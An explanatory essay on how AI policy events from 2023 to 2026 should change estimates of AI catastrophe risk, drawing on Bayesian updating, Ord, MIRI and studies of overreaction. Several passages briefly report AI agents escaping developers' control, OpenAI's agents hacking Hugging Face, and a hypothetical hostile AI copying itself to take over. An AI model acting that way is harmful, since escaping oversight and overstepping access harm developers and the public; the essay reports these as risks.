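*Have we already lost?* (2026), a series of posts published that April, gives a fuller account of why someone working on AI safety might have become more pessimistic. The writer had helped to propose responsible scaling policies, in which companies promise to stop developing a model if tests show dangerous abilities that they cannot handle. As the first part explains, the plan that the writer and many colleagues shared in 2024 was to use such promises to gain time, build AI systems good enough to speed up research but not yet too dangerous, and have those systems help solve the remaining technical and political problems.

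By 2026 the writer saw five reasons to doubt the plan:

- Companies' voluntary promises seemed unlikely to hold. Most policies were looser than Anthropic's, and Anthropic had since relaxed its own.
- AI was improving fast enough that nobody could rule out almost complete automation of programming by 2028.
- The most ambitious technical research, including attempts to work out in detail how models function inside, had mostly not paid off.
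- Anthropic had absorbed most of the field's talent, which left few people outside the company to notice or correct its mistakes.
- The US administration openly opposed AI safety.

The last reason begins with the November 2024 election, when the writer concluded from early results that people working on AI governance were "playing on hard mode". The administration then revoked or opposed many of the developments the writer had considered good signs. It also antagonized allies whose help any international agreement would need, and labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute.

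The writer is pessimistic but gives no probability before or after, so this doesn't count as a revised p(doom). It's also hard to say how much of the pessimism is political, because four of the five reasons concern companies, technology or the safety community, although weak regulation makes broken promises more dangerous.

*Have we already lost?* (2026) gives its reasons for answering no in its third part, and some of them are political. Voters of both parties distrust AI, though mostly because of jobs and electricity. Most government safety institutes still existed, and many had grown. The quarrel with Europe might even help, because European governments that were prepared to defy Washington over Greenland might also defy it over a dangerous AI project. One reader asked what a European leader could do to slow down an American company, and the best option the reader could suggest was for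 the Netherlands to withhold the machines that Taiwan needs to make advanced chips.

Other reasons are technical. Improvised methods of aligning and controlling models had kept working for longer than some people expected, and the writer had not seen models try to sabotage the companies that built them. Anthropic had also caught up with OpenAI, so plans that relied on a careful company being in the lead had become more plausible. A reader who accepted every item on both lists could reasonably raise or lower their p(doom) from its 2024 level.

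*The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier*, an Atlantic article by Wong (2025), quotes Nate Soares, president of MIRI, as saying that "we've run out of time" to put adequate safeguards in place. His reason was the speed of the industry, not the change of government. Max Tegmark likewise complained that the companies had no plan for controlling what they might build within two years. Wong himself wrote that the administration was in effect telling the industry to go even faster. Neither Soares nor Tegmark reported a changed probability of catastrophe. Two of the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI wipes out humanity, had pushed back the date at which they expected superintelligence.

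*The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, Obsolete's introduction to the interviews that MIT Technology Review published in December, summarizes conversations with 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety. Most said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before, and one of them, Jeffrey Ladish, thanked God for the extra time. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, said that "AI policy seems to be getting worse". Later arrival should lower the probability of catastrophe by a given date, but worse policy should raise it, so the direction of any overall change is unclear. Geoffrey Hinton was encouraged by China's leaders, who he thought understood the dangers much better because many of them are engineers.

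### The defence of the reversal

Supporters of the new policy denied that it had made anyone less safe, some because they thought the danger was largely imaginary. In the second half of 2025, after OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed many users, David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence a harmful distraction. If they were right, Biden's rules had protected against very little. But a disappointing model is evidence about how soon advanced AI will arrive, and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told MIT Technology Review that the case for concern "isn't about imminence".

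A stronger defence is that the old rules did little even if the danger is real. Biden's order left companies free to release what they liked, so revoking it can't have removed much direct protection. By the same argument, people should hardly have lowered their estimates when Biden signed it in 2023. They could still have lowered them because the order suggested that stricter rules would follow, but then its revocation was a reason to raise them again.

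The Action Plan also contained more safety work than the speeches suggested. Mowshowitz, who had expected much worse, found a programme to advance interpretability (the study of how models work internally), AI control and resistance to attack, along with plans for testbeds and better methods of measuring what AI can do. His main complaints were that many provisions had little force and that the plan left out important things. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, highlighted the proposal for the government to evaluate the most powerful models for national security risks, including cyberattacks. Frazier (2025), in *What Comes Next in AI Regulation?*, noted that many observers called the plan "not bad", and quoted Brad Carson, who leads a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, as calling it "cautiously promising". This reception is good evidence that the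 plan was better than its critics had feared, but weaker evidence that it made people safer than they had been under Biden, because expectations had fallen so far.

Many supporters of the reversal put most weight on competition with China. In the December order, Trump described the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and argued that American companies could not win it under fifty different sets of state rules. Whether this argument bears on p(doom) depends on what counts as doom. Some people include a permanent dictatorship built on Chinese AI, and an American victory could lower their estimate. Others mean extinction by an AI that nobody controls, and Mowshowitz remarked that the most likely winners of the race are the AIs themselves. An American victory would make that outcome less likely only if the Americans were more careful or used their lead to slow down.

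The administration did not consistently follow the argument that losing to China is the greater danger. Sacks had pressed for looser limits on selling powerful chips to China, which would increase that danger by helping China catch up. A critic quoted in Transformer's *Trump's surprisingly OK AI Action Plan* complained that the chip sales under dispute that summer served "one chipmaker's near-term profits" at the expense of American dominance.

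### What remained of the gains of 2023

Trump's executive order of December 2025 endangered state AI safety laws, although it could not repeal them. It relied on lawsuits, which courts might reject, and on the threat to withhold money. The order required the commerce secretary to list any state law that might force developers to disclose information in breach of the constitutional right to free speech. Officials could try to include laws that require companies to publish their safety plans. Trump's officials also pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or drop AI safety bills.

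The larger states went ahead with their own AI laws anyway. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which Mowshowitz had hoped the administration would spare, takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026), it will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028.

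The European Union kept its AI Act but delayed part of it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that lawmakers postponed the duties for "high-risk" systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties mostly concern AI in sensitive uses such as hiring and policing. The separate provisions on the most powerful general-purpose models, which France, Germany and Italy had tried to soften in 2023, matter more to the risk of catastrophe.

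On paper, then, American developers will soon face stricter rules in some respects than they did under Biden, who never required independent audits. But the states have no intelligence agencies to help them judge whether a model threatens national security, and they cannot negotiate a treaty with China. Of the gains made in 2023, the reversal most damaged the progress towards binding international commitments that some people expected after Bletchley, and state laws cannot make up for that.

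The EA Forum respondent who lowered their estimate from 30% to 25% did so mainly because governments had begun to take AI seriously. Someone who reasoned the same way should have added back some of those five points in 2025, but not all of them, because state legislatures, the European Union and the British institute continued their work on AI. The states' persistence supports Matthew Barnett's view that regulation does not depend on one group of advisers. Biden's order lasted less than fifteen months, which shows that Barnett was also right to look beyond any single measure. An estimate that covers a decade or more has to allow for several such changes in federal policy. Another had already come by May 2026, when the federal government returned to testing models.

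## The case that policy news should barely move the estimate

Someone who gave much weight to each change in American policy between October 2023 and May 2026 would have lowered their p(doom), raised it and lowered it again. But there are reasons to think the estimate should hardly have moved. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares believe that aligning a superintelligence is so hard that ordinary regulation cannot prevent a catastrophe. Toby Ord thinks good policy helps, but that the form the technology happened to take has so far mattered more.

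### Why ordinary regulation might not help

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with anything like current techniques and understanding would cause human extinction. If they are right, no law can make a company build one safely, because nobody knows how. Government testers could discover that a model was dangerous, but its developer could not fix it and could only stop. If one company stopped, its competitors would carry on. Testing and reporting rules would therefore reduce the risk only if they led everyone to stop.

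Ending the race would not be enough either. In September 2025 MIRI considered a world with a single AI project under tight international controls and a ban on all others. No summit has proposed anything so strict, yet MIRI thought everyone dying was still by far the most likely outcome. *Announcing* (2026) reports that MIRI's researchers compared several ways of governing AI and found that all of them except a halt carried an unacceptably large risk of catastrophe.

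One reader of Matthew Barnett's essay on the social response to AI risk found the events of autumn 2023 slightly encouraging, because they made it slightly more likely that governments would one day agree to halt AI development entirely. But engineers who deploy other dangerous technologies can usually answer basic questions about how those technologies work and predict what they will do. Without that kind of understanding of AI, the reader wrote, "little short of a Stop is going to reduce my alarm much".

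A person can welcome a summit and still report the same p(doom). Suppose, for illustration, that someone thinks catastrophe is 95% likely without a halt and 10% likely with one, and gives a halt a 2% chance. Their p(doom) is about 93%. If a summit persuades them to raise the chance of a halt to 4%, their p(doom) falls to about 92%. They have good reason to be pleased, since the one outcome they think would save most people is now twice as likely, but if they round to the nearest ten percent, they will report 90% both times.

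Bad news has just as little effect. If the repeal of Biden's order convinced the same person that a halt was impossible, their p(doom) would rise only to 95%. Yudkowsky once told a reporter that there was a 99.5% chance that AI would kill him, and no political setback could raise that estimate by more than half a percentage point.

### How the news changed plans

The events of 2023 did little to change MIRI's view of alignment, but they changed what the organisation did. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky had announced, ostensibly as a joke, that its new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes him as writing that humanity was not going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". The claim about effort was a prediction about society, and the political response in 2023 counted against it, at least in part.

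In its 2024 strategy, MIRI still thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance quickly enough to prevent extinction. But it noted that many more people, including policymakers, had begun to discuss the danger since ChatGPT came out. It moved its main effort from technical research to policy and public communication, to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. MIRI acknowledged that policymakers mostly work through compromise, but believed that nothing less than a shutdown would be enough.

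MIRI's new strategy was a reasonable response to a small change in probability. If research has almost no chance of succeeding in time and a halt has a slightly better one, an organisation should work on the halt, even if it still expects to fail. MIRI's staff could therefore have taken the news into account and changed strategy while remaining almost as pessimistic as before.

Soares's own outlook has long been steady. *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade* (Gioino, October 2026) reported that he has paid nothing into his retirement account for ten years because he expects AI to kill everyone. Those ten years include both the Bletchley summit and the American reversal. Retirement saving is a crude measure, since someone might stop saving when they put the probability of catastrophe at 30% and see no reason to resume when they lowered it to 20%. But Soares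 also gave a rough estimate that humanity more likely than not had less than ten years left.

Soares's figure is unconditional, unlike the title of his book, so political news could change it even if he remained certain about what a superintelligence would do.

### Which political event would matter

An event would move this kind of estimate if it opened a credible route to an international halt that governments could enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) presents an illustrative treaty drafted by MIRI's governance researchers. Under it, countries would prohibit research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect, and would use several overlapping verification methods to check each other's compliance.

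Scher and colleagues believe that the treaty would be technically sufficient if countries adopted it today. They add that the political will does not yet exist, and that advances in AI could make the treaty less effective. If they do, someone who relies on a halt should become more pessimistic in a year when nothing political happens, because the same treaty would do less good at the end of the year than at the beginning.

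By this standard, it would be major news if the United States and China began negotiating how to verify a halt, but not if they issued another declaration of shared concern. Much of the evidence so far is of the weaker kind. MIRI has collected statements by Chinese officials and other prominent figures to show that China has been willing to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017. That willingness makes a treaty possible, but it is a much weaker commitment than agreeing to inspections.

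Yudkowsky and Soares value political attention. Their September 2026 review mentions that the book won praise from people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon, and that Representative Brad Sherman held it up in Congress. But the review's account of the year itself starts with technology, including a model with the hacking ability of a nation state and that summer's incidents of AI agents escaping their developers' control. Someone who thinks safety depends on technical understanding that nobody has would naturally give such developments more weight than a policy change in Washington.

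### Whether alignment is that hard

The claim that only a halt would help depends on how hard alignment is, which people who have studied it disagree about. The reader who wanted a "Stop" suspected that this disagreement also explained much of the dispute over how attentive humanity had been. Someone who thinks moderate precautions would be enough will find the measures of 2023 much more encouraging than someone who doesn't. Barnett likewise acknowledged that his objections to proposals for a pause often came down to a disagreement about alignment rather than about how society would respond.

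Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares offer little evidence for such a confident conclusion and tell stories that nobody could test. The three have a stake in the matter, since they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they say that critics accuse them of work that will destroy the world. Still, their complaint identifies a real weakness. A person can reasonably ignore most policy news if other evidence, such as a reliable method of reading a model's goals, would change their mind. But if only surviving a superintelligence would change it, their steady p(doom) is not a sign of careful judgement.

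A less absolute view is that slowing AI down would help even without stopping it. In July 2026 six writers, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen, who had both worked on *AI 2027*, proposed that the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes Larsen as wanting to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. Kokotajlo argued that delay gives society more time to prepare and to solve the problems. If he is right, each measure that delays AI reduces the risk somewhat, and people should lower their p(doom) even for measures well short of a halt. Someone who agrees with MIRI can answer that ten years may not be enough. Nobody knows how many years of research the problem needs, so the size of the revision depends on a guess about that number.

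By November 2026, people who did not think alignment was nearly impossible were also calling for a pause, because they thought so little time was left. Nikola Jurkovic suggested a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines* (2026), he accepts that the leading company might solve alignment during an intelligence explosion. If it doesn't, he thinks there is a substantial chance that only a pause or drastic slowdown within the next 6 to 12 months could prevent catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano also thought an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months and wanted a pause until alignment and security were much better.

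Short timelines make most policy news less important, because a law that takes three years to pass and enforce would come too late. Jurkovic recommended pressing the companies to slow down without government involvement. He thought lobbying Washington was promising only after an incident about ten times as severe as the one in July, when OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face. But he also recommended lobbying California for a law or executive order that would impose a pause or slowdown within a year. On his assumptions, such a state order could matter more than everything Washington did between 2023 and 2025.

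### When the technology matters more than the policy

Ord's case does not depend on alignment being nearly impossible. In *The Precipice Revisited*, from February 2024, he reviewed what had changed since he gave his estimate of one in ten in *The Precipice*. He called the shift in the Overton window over the previous 16 months "amazing" and welcomed the chip export controls, Biden's order, the Bletchley Declaration and the new safety institutes. But he found "no clear direction for the overall risk" because of two other changes.

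The race between companies had become worse. OpenAI and Google's DeepMind had competed for years, but in 2023 Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to challenge Google's search business, and some of the world's largest companies joined in. Ord feared that these large companies understood the dangers less well than the laboratories did. He thought they would push for riskier releases, resist helpful regulation and make it harder for a laboratory to stop if its system seemed too dangerous.

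The technology had also changed, with mixed effects. When Ord wrote his book, the leading systems were agents that learned to win games such as Go and had no information about human values. Language models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, including novels and moral philosophy, so the problem was now getting them to act on human values rather than telling them what those values were. They also weren't agents by default, so the classic scenario of a machine relentlessly pursuing its goal did not directly apply. And because they learned from human text, Ord thought their abilities might level off near the best human performance. On the other hand, they required so much computing power that once-cautious laboratories had come to depend on corporate partners who wanted products quickly.

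In 2025 Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on high-impact careers, asked Ord on its podcast whether his one-in-ten estimate had gone up or down. Ord answered, "I'm not sure." He thought it fortunate that the easiest way to build capable AI had turned out to involve imitating people. He said the biggest effects on safety had come from "somewhat random aspects" of the technology rather than from deliberate attempts to steer it. He remained very concerned about racing, and saw evidence that developers would cut corners to win.

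Another of these accidents, which no government had planned, was a change in how companies improved their models. When much larger training runs gave disappointing results, they began to let models use more computation on each answer. Ord estimated that matching two generations of progress this way could make a system 10,000 times as expensive to use, so that work expected to cost a dollar an hour would cost $10,000. Wiblin observed that at that price a hostile superhuman AI could not run enough copies of itself to take over, and that researchers could study such systems for years before they became cheap. Ord agreed, although he expected the cost to fall in time.

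Ord accepts that political events can change a risk. In the 2024 talk he judged that the danger from nuclear weapons had risen, mainly because Russia had invaded Ukraine and the last major arms treaty between Russia and the United States was about to expire. Nuclear weapons are an old technology, so changes in the danger come mostly from politics. AI itself was changing so much that he could see a clear improvement in governance and still not know whether the total risk had risen or fallen.

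### Whether the pattern will continue

Ord's figure might have stayed at one in ten even if policy had mattered a good deal. He explained that he usually rounds his estimates to the nearest factor of ten, which turns any probability between about 3% and 32% into one in ten. The EA Forum respondent's fall from 30% to 25% would not show after such rounding. Ord's original figure also allowed for a serious effort to reduce the risks, so he had already partly expected the one governments began in 2023.

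His argument also concerns a past accident, whose effects can be undone. Language models were not agents by default, but companies turned them into agents, and by 2026 some of these were acting against their developers' wishes. Ord had pointed out in 2024 that governments could outlaw advanced agents and keep the benefits of other systems. The accident that made AI safer also gave governments an unusually good opportunity to reduce the risk through policy, but the development of agents since then has made such a ban much harder to introduce.

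The policies of those years were also weak, so their small effect is little evidence of what stronger ones could do. In September 2026, scholars at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, discussed which regulatory actions are necessary to prevent AI's risks in *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?* Tom Wheeler, a Brookings scholar, argued that month that safety requires more than industry self-regulation. In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objected that the voluntary accord between Trump and the leading companies let the companies decide how much oversight they would have. Someone who accepts his criticism could leave their p(doom) unchanged after the accord and still lower it substantially after a binding law.

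The right time for strong measures may also come later than 2023. Brookings' 2025 *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* approved of policymakers' turn towards more urgent problems at the Paris summit, but only for the time being, and stressed that they must understand the existential threat as AI approaches human abilities. On the timelines that Jurkovic and Christiano now give, that time has come. Ord's figures also depend heavily on human choices. He thought the total risk would be about twice as high if humanity carried on as usual, so convincing evidence that no serious response was coming would be a reason to double the estimate.

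## How to calculate what a policy event is worth

Toby Ord's figures imply that governments' response could halve or double the risk, but they don't show how far one law or summit should move anyone's estimate. That depends partly on whether the event makes people safer or only shows that they were already safer than they thought.

### Changing the risk and learning about it

Ord reviewed the danger from climate change in 2024 and thought it had fallen for two separate reasons. First, people had responded to the threat and reduced emissions below what they would otherwise have been, so the worst of the standard emissions pathways no longer looked realistic. Second, scientists had learned more about how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles. For 40 years their likely range had been 1.5–4.5°C, with about a one in six chance that the true figure was higher. The Intergovernmental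 Panel on Climate Change has since narrowed that range to 2.5–4°C. Lower emissions reduced the risk itself, while the research showed that extreme warming had been less likely all along than people feared. Ord called this second kind of change "not causal, but evidential".

A summit can change the risk of catastrophe and also be evidence about how large that risk is. The Bletchley summit reduced the risk if it helped governments to cooperate, or if the safety institutes launched around it go on to catch dangerous models. It was also evidence that governments were more willing to act on AI than many people had assumed. If a storm had forced Rishi Sunak to cancel the meeting the night before, the world would have lost whatever good the meeting did, but the governments would have been just as willing to act, and observers would have known it.

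The blogger Scott Alexander similarly argues in *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024) that a dramatic event may teach well-informed people almost nothing and still change what they can do together. Hollywood insiders knew about sexual abuse in the industry long before the allegations against Harvey Weinstein. The scandal mattered because everyone who wanted a campaign against abuse suddenly expected others to join it, which made the campaign worth joining. An AI summit could do the same for officials who had worried in private. This causal effect could be large even if nobody at the summit learned anything about AI.

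Repealing a policy ends its direct effects but not all of its value as evidence. When Trump revoked Biden's executive order, its reporting requirements ended. The fact that an American government was once willing to impose them is still evidence about what governments will do, and the revocation adds evidence about how easily a successor can reverse such a policy.

A policy event may greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe and still give no reason to revise an estimate of that risk. Someone who was certain that a treaty would be signed and would halve the risk should have halved their p(doom) before the signing. The treaty's benefit is the difference between the world with it and the world without it, but the revision depends on how far events differ from what the person expected.

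### The value of one event

The formula for an all-things-considered estimate can be written more briefly as

P = r·a + (1 − r)·b

where r is the chance of an adequate government response, a is the risk of catastrophe with that response, and b is the risk without it. This is the same as P = b − r(b − a). If a and b stay fixed, a change in r therefore moves P by that change multiplied by the gap b − a.

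For example, if a is 10%, b is 40% and r is one third, P is 30%. If good news raises r to one half, P falls to 25%. One EA Forum respondent reported the same fall at the end of 2023.

To justify that fall, the news must have a likelihood ratio of 2, meaning that it was twice as probable if an adequate response is coming as if none is. The odds of an adequate response then double, from 1:2 to 1:1. Someone might think, for example, that Biden had a 30% chance of signing his order if American governments will eventually do enough, and a 15% chance if they never will. A cynic might answer that a government with no serious intentions is just as likely to sign such an order, since it is an easy way to look active. The likelihood ratio would then be 1, and P would stay at 30%.

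The gap between a and b matters as much as the strength of the evidence. Someone with a = 25% and b = 32.5% also starts at 30% when r is one third, but could reach 25% only if they became certain of an adequate response. The table gives P for both people as r changes.

| Risk with and without an adequate response | r = 1/4 | r = 1/3 | r = 1/2 | r = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 10%, b = 40% | 32.5% | 30% | 25% | 10% |
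| a = 25%, b = 32.5% | 30.6% | 30% | 28.75% | 25% |

A repeal that returns r to one third returns P to the original 30%. The person made that estimate before the measure existed, so losing the measure doesn't by itself justify a higher one. To go above 30%, they have to believe that an adequate response is now less likely than it seemed before the order. If r falls to one quarter, P rises to 32.5%. Lowering r from one half to one quarter takes evidence that is three times as probable if no adequate response is coming as if one is. The revocation of Biden's order alone might not be that strong. The Trump administration's later attack on state laws and its quarrels with allies are more likely to qualify, since they threatened responses that had still looked possible in early 2023.

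Matthew Barnett's view implies a smaller revision. In the comments on *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk*, he explained that his claim was about how well society would respond at each stage, given what AI could do by then. On that view, one government might easily repeal early rules, and a later one might still adopt strong rules in time. The repeal would then be almost as likely if an adequate response is coming as if it isn't, so r should barely fall.

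News can also change a and b. If a new safety institute makes AI slightly safer even when no adequate response follows, b might fall from 40% to 38%, which lowers P from 30% to 28.7% with r still at one third. But a and b can rise when a government acts because AI has turned out to be more dangerous, as the American government did in 2026 after it saw what Anthropic's Mythos could do. Suppose such news raises r from one third to one half but also raises a to 15% and b to 45%. P is still 30%, and an observer would wrongly conclude that the person had ignored the news.

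Hardly anyone publishes all three numbers, but published figures sometimes constrain them. In April 2023, Paul Christiano put the probability of AI takeover at 15% overall and around 50% if nobody tried to prevent it. If we treat the efforts he expected as the response in the formula, r must have been at least 70%, even if those efforts would remove the danger completely. So he already expected a lot of effort before Biden's order or the Bletchley summit. Confirmation that it was coming could lower his estimate by at most 15 points, whereas proof that nobody would try could raise it by 35. The efforts he expected include voluntary work by companies, so government news alone should change his estimate by less than this in either direction.

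### News that people expected

Suppose that an event had a 20% chance of happening and that it lowers P from 30% to 25%. If it doesn't happen, P should rise to 31.25%. The two possible later estimates, weighted by their chances, have to average out to the present one:

0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 31.25% = 30%

Someone might plan to lower their p(doom) from 30% to 25% if Biden signs an order, and to leave it at 30% if he doesn't. If they think he has a 20% chance of signing, their estimate should already be 29%. This mistake is easy to make because only a signing makes the news. A person who lowers their p(doom) at each summit should also raise it a little each year that a summit could have taken place but didn't.

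The more confidently a person expected an event, the less they can learn from it. If r was one third and the event had an 80% chance, r can rise to at most five twelfths, even if the event was certain to happen in every future with an adequate response. With a and b at 10% and 40%, P can then fall no lower than 27.5%, or about 29.5% if the event had a 95% chance. Barnett, who had expected regulation, was close to this position. Aaron Bergman, who would once have given such a response about a 1% chance, could have made a much larger revision. But a surprising event doesn't always justify a large revision. If it was equally unlikely whether or not an adequate response was coming, it is no evidence about r.

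Alexander works through a similar case in which someone gives equal credence to two theories about pandemics caused by lab leaks. The first theory puts the probability of such a pandemic at 33% per decade, and the second puts it at 10%, so the person's overall estimate is about 21%. They should raise that estimate to 27.5% if a lab leak causes a pandemic in the next decade, and lower it to about 20% if none does. A sensible government would worry about dangerous virus research at any of these probabilities.

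Alexander warns that people who draw large lessons from single events will swing from one extreme to the other. After the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, effective altruists learned to denounce a deceptive chief executive early. After OpenAI's board tried and failed to remove its own chief executive, they learned not to accuse one without firm proof. Someone who became hopeful about governments at Bletchley and gave up on them in Paris 15 months later may have made the same mistake. Alexander allows for exceptions, because a single event can expose a fault in a person's whole picture of the world, and one they thought almost impossible should change their mind. In 2023 this applied to people who had believed that governments would never take AI risk seriously, but not to people who had merely thought governments slow.

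### Predictable changes of mind

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote *Predictable updating about AI risk* in May 2023, before most of that year's government measures. He noticed that many people became much more worried about AI whenever they tried an impressive new model, although they had expected models to improve. He argued that if they could foresee the model and their reaction to it, they should have been that worried already.

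He corrected a common misunderstanding of this rule. Only the average of the possible changes has to be zero, so a rational person can often predict the direction in which they will change their mind. Someone who is 99% sure that Trump has won an election, and is about to open a newspaper that will settle it, should expect to become more confident. But they can't raise their estimate in advance, because the 99% chance of gaining one point is balanced by a 1% chance of losing 99.

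Carlsmith's main example has the same form as the formula above. If a person thinks there is an 80% chance that GPT-6 will be "scary smart", and would put doom at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't, their p(doom) today should be 42%. If they say 10% because GPT-6 still feels remote, their present estimate is inconsistent with the one they expect to give later. Carlsmith had made this mistake himself. In 2021 he put the risk of catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build sufficiently advanced AI by then at 65%. Together the figures implied that he would put the risk at only about 8% when he actually faced such machines. He realized that he would be far more worried than that, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

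The argument applies to politics. In November 2023, everyone knew that the United States would elect a president a year later and that a new president could revoke an executive order with a signature. Suppose someone had lowered their p(doom) from 30% to 25% because of Biden's order, thought the order had a 50% chance of being repealed, and would return to 30% if it was. They should then have planned to drop to 20% if the order survived, so that the two outcomes averaged 25%. If they would have stayed at 25% instead, their estimate in November 2023 should have been 27.5%, and they had lowered it by twice as much as they should have.

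At the time, one commenter on Barnett's essay listed reasons why the trend towards regulation might not continue smoothly, or might even reverse, and another expected opponents of regulation to lobby harder. But people can know about a risk without feeling it. Carlsmith compares AI to a war, in which recruits may know that the trenches will be horrible but not grasp it until they arrive. A forecaster who had always known that a future government might dismiss AI safety could still be shaken to hear JD Vance do so in Paris.

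Someone's estimate can rise steadily without any error in their reasoning. Carlsmith borrows an example from the researcher Katja Grace, in which a passenger on a river boat thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. They think a waterfall, if there is one, has a 10% chance of being big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. They also expect to pass a sign after one mile if there is no waterfall. They will probably see no sign, and their estimate will then rise to 10%. Someone who thinks that governments will act only after an AI disaster is in a similar position. They should expect to grow a little more worried in each uneventful year, and much less worried if a disaster comes and governments respond well.

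Such predictable worry has limits. The chance that a probability will ever rise to x times its current value cannot exceed 1/x, so a person at 25% can give at most a 50% chance to ever reaching 50%. The same person could consistently think a return to 30% quite likely, because it is a much smaller change.

Carlsmith does not want people to apply these rules too strictly to themselves. People don't have a complete set of probabilities for everything they might later learn, and someone who realizes that their old estimate was wrong should say "oops" and change it. Some revisions in 2023 may have been like this, with a summit prompting people to correct an old mistake about governments. Grace suggested to him that people may also keep only some of the evidence in mind at once, so their estimate depends on what they are thinking about. If so, someone's p(doom) could fall in the week of a summit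 and return to its earlier level a month later, even though they had learned little.

### A test for overreaction

It is hard to say whether one person revised an estimate too much, because nobody knows what the right estimate was. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, got around this problem with the idea that a rational person who keeps changing their mind must be learning something, and so should on average become more certain.

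They measure movement by squaring each change in a person's probability and adding up the squares. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is highest when p is 50% and zero when p is 0% or 100%. For a Bayesian, meaning someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof is short. If a belief goes from p to q, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

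(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)

A Bayesian's later belief q must equal p on average, so the right-hand side is zero on average.

If a person's p(doom) goes from 30% to 25% and back to 30%, the movement is 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.005. Uncertainty is 0.21 at both the start and the end, so it hasn't fallen.

This doesn't show that they overreacted, because the two quantities have to match only across everything that might have happened. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that an order had a 20% chance, and that a repeal would then have a 50% chance. A perfectly rational person faces these possibilities:

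| What happens | Chance | P(doom) | Movement | Fall in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order | 80% | 30% → 31.25% | 0.00016 | −0.00484 |
| Order, then repeal | 10% | 30% → 25% → 30% | 0.005 | 0 |
| Order, no repeal | 10% | 30% → 25% → 20% | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| Weighted average | | | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |

This person makes the round trip in one of the three cases. An observer would need to see much more movement in a single person's record to reject the hypothesis that the person is rational. Augenblick and Rabin derive a bound under which a Bayesian who starts at 30% has less than a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.5, which would take some 500 round trips between 30% and 25%.

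A pattern across many people would be stronger evidence of overreaction. If hundreds of people kept lowering their estimates after good political news and raising them again after bad news, and ended up no more certain than before, they would probably be overreacting. But people who follow the same events don't provide independent evidence. A thousand rational people could all make the round trip in the table because they all lived through the same order and repeal. A convincing test would need many people's estimates over many events, some of which turned out well. Augenblick and Rabin recommend using their main test only when total movement across the data is at least 3, which would take about 600 such round trips.

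In a 2019 version of the paper, they analysed nearly 600,000 probabilities that 3,408 forecasters gave for 291 geopolitical events, and allowed for forecasters seeing the same news. The forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified. Those whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to overreact in the second, which suggests that overreaction is partly a personal trait. In *How Much Can I Make?*, Brown and Chan (2025) applied the same test to a representative survey of what people expected to earn, and found more than five times as much movement as the fall in uncertainty justified.

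Random variation is a bigger problem for p(doom) than for most forecasts. If two answers Christiano gave a year apart varied as much as the 50%, 66% and 33% he might give on successive days, the noise alone would produce an average movement of about 0.036, seven times that of the round trip from 30% to 25% and back. Augenblick and Rabin think swings this large may deserve to count as irrational if the person's real belief is changing, not only the figure they report. Either way, we could not conclude from the swings that policy news had caused them.

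The test also misses some errors. Someone who ignores every political event passes it, however important the events were. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that another test may be better at catching people who overreact to news and soon correct themselves, which is what critics of political revisions suspect. That test checks whether a fall in someone's estimate makes a rise more likely next time, which it shouldn't for a Bayesian.

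There is some reason to expect people to overreact to policy news in particular. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people clues of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. Participants overreacted to clues with likelihood ratios below 1.5 and underreacted to those with ratios of 2 or more. They treated the weakest clues as twice as strong as they were. Prices of options on the American stock market followed a similar pattern. They moved too much when the outcome was months away and stopped doing so only in about the last two weeks.

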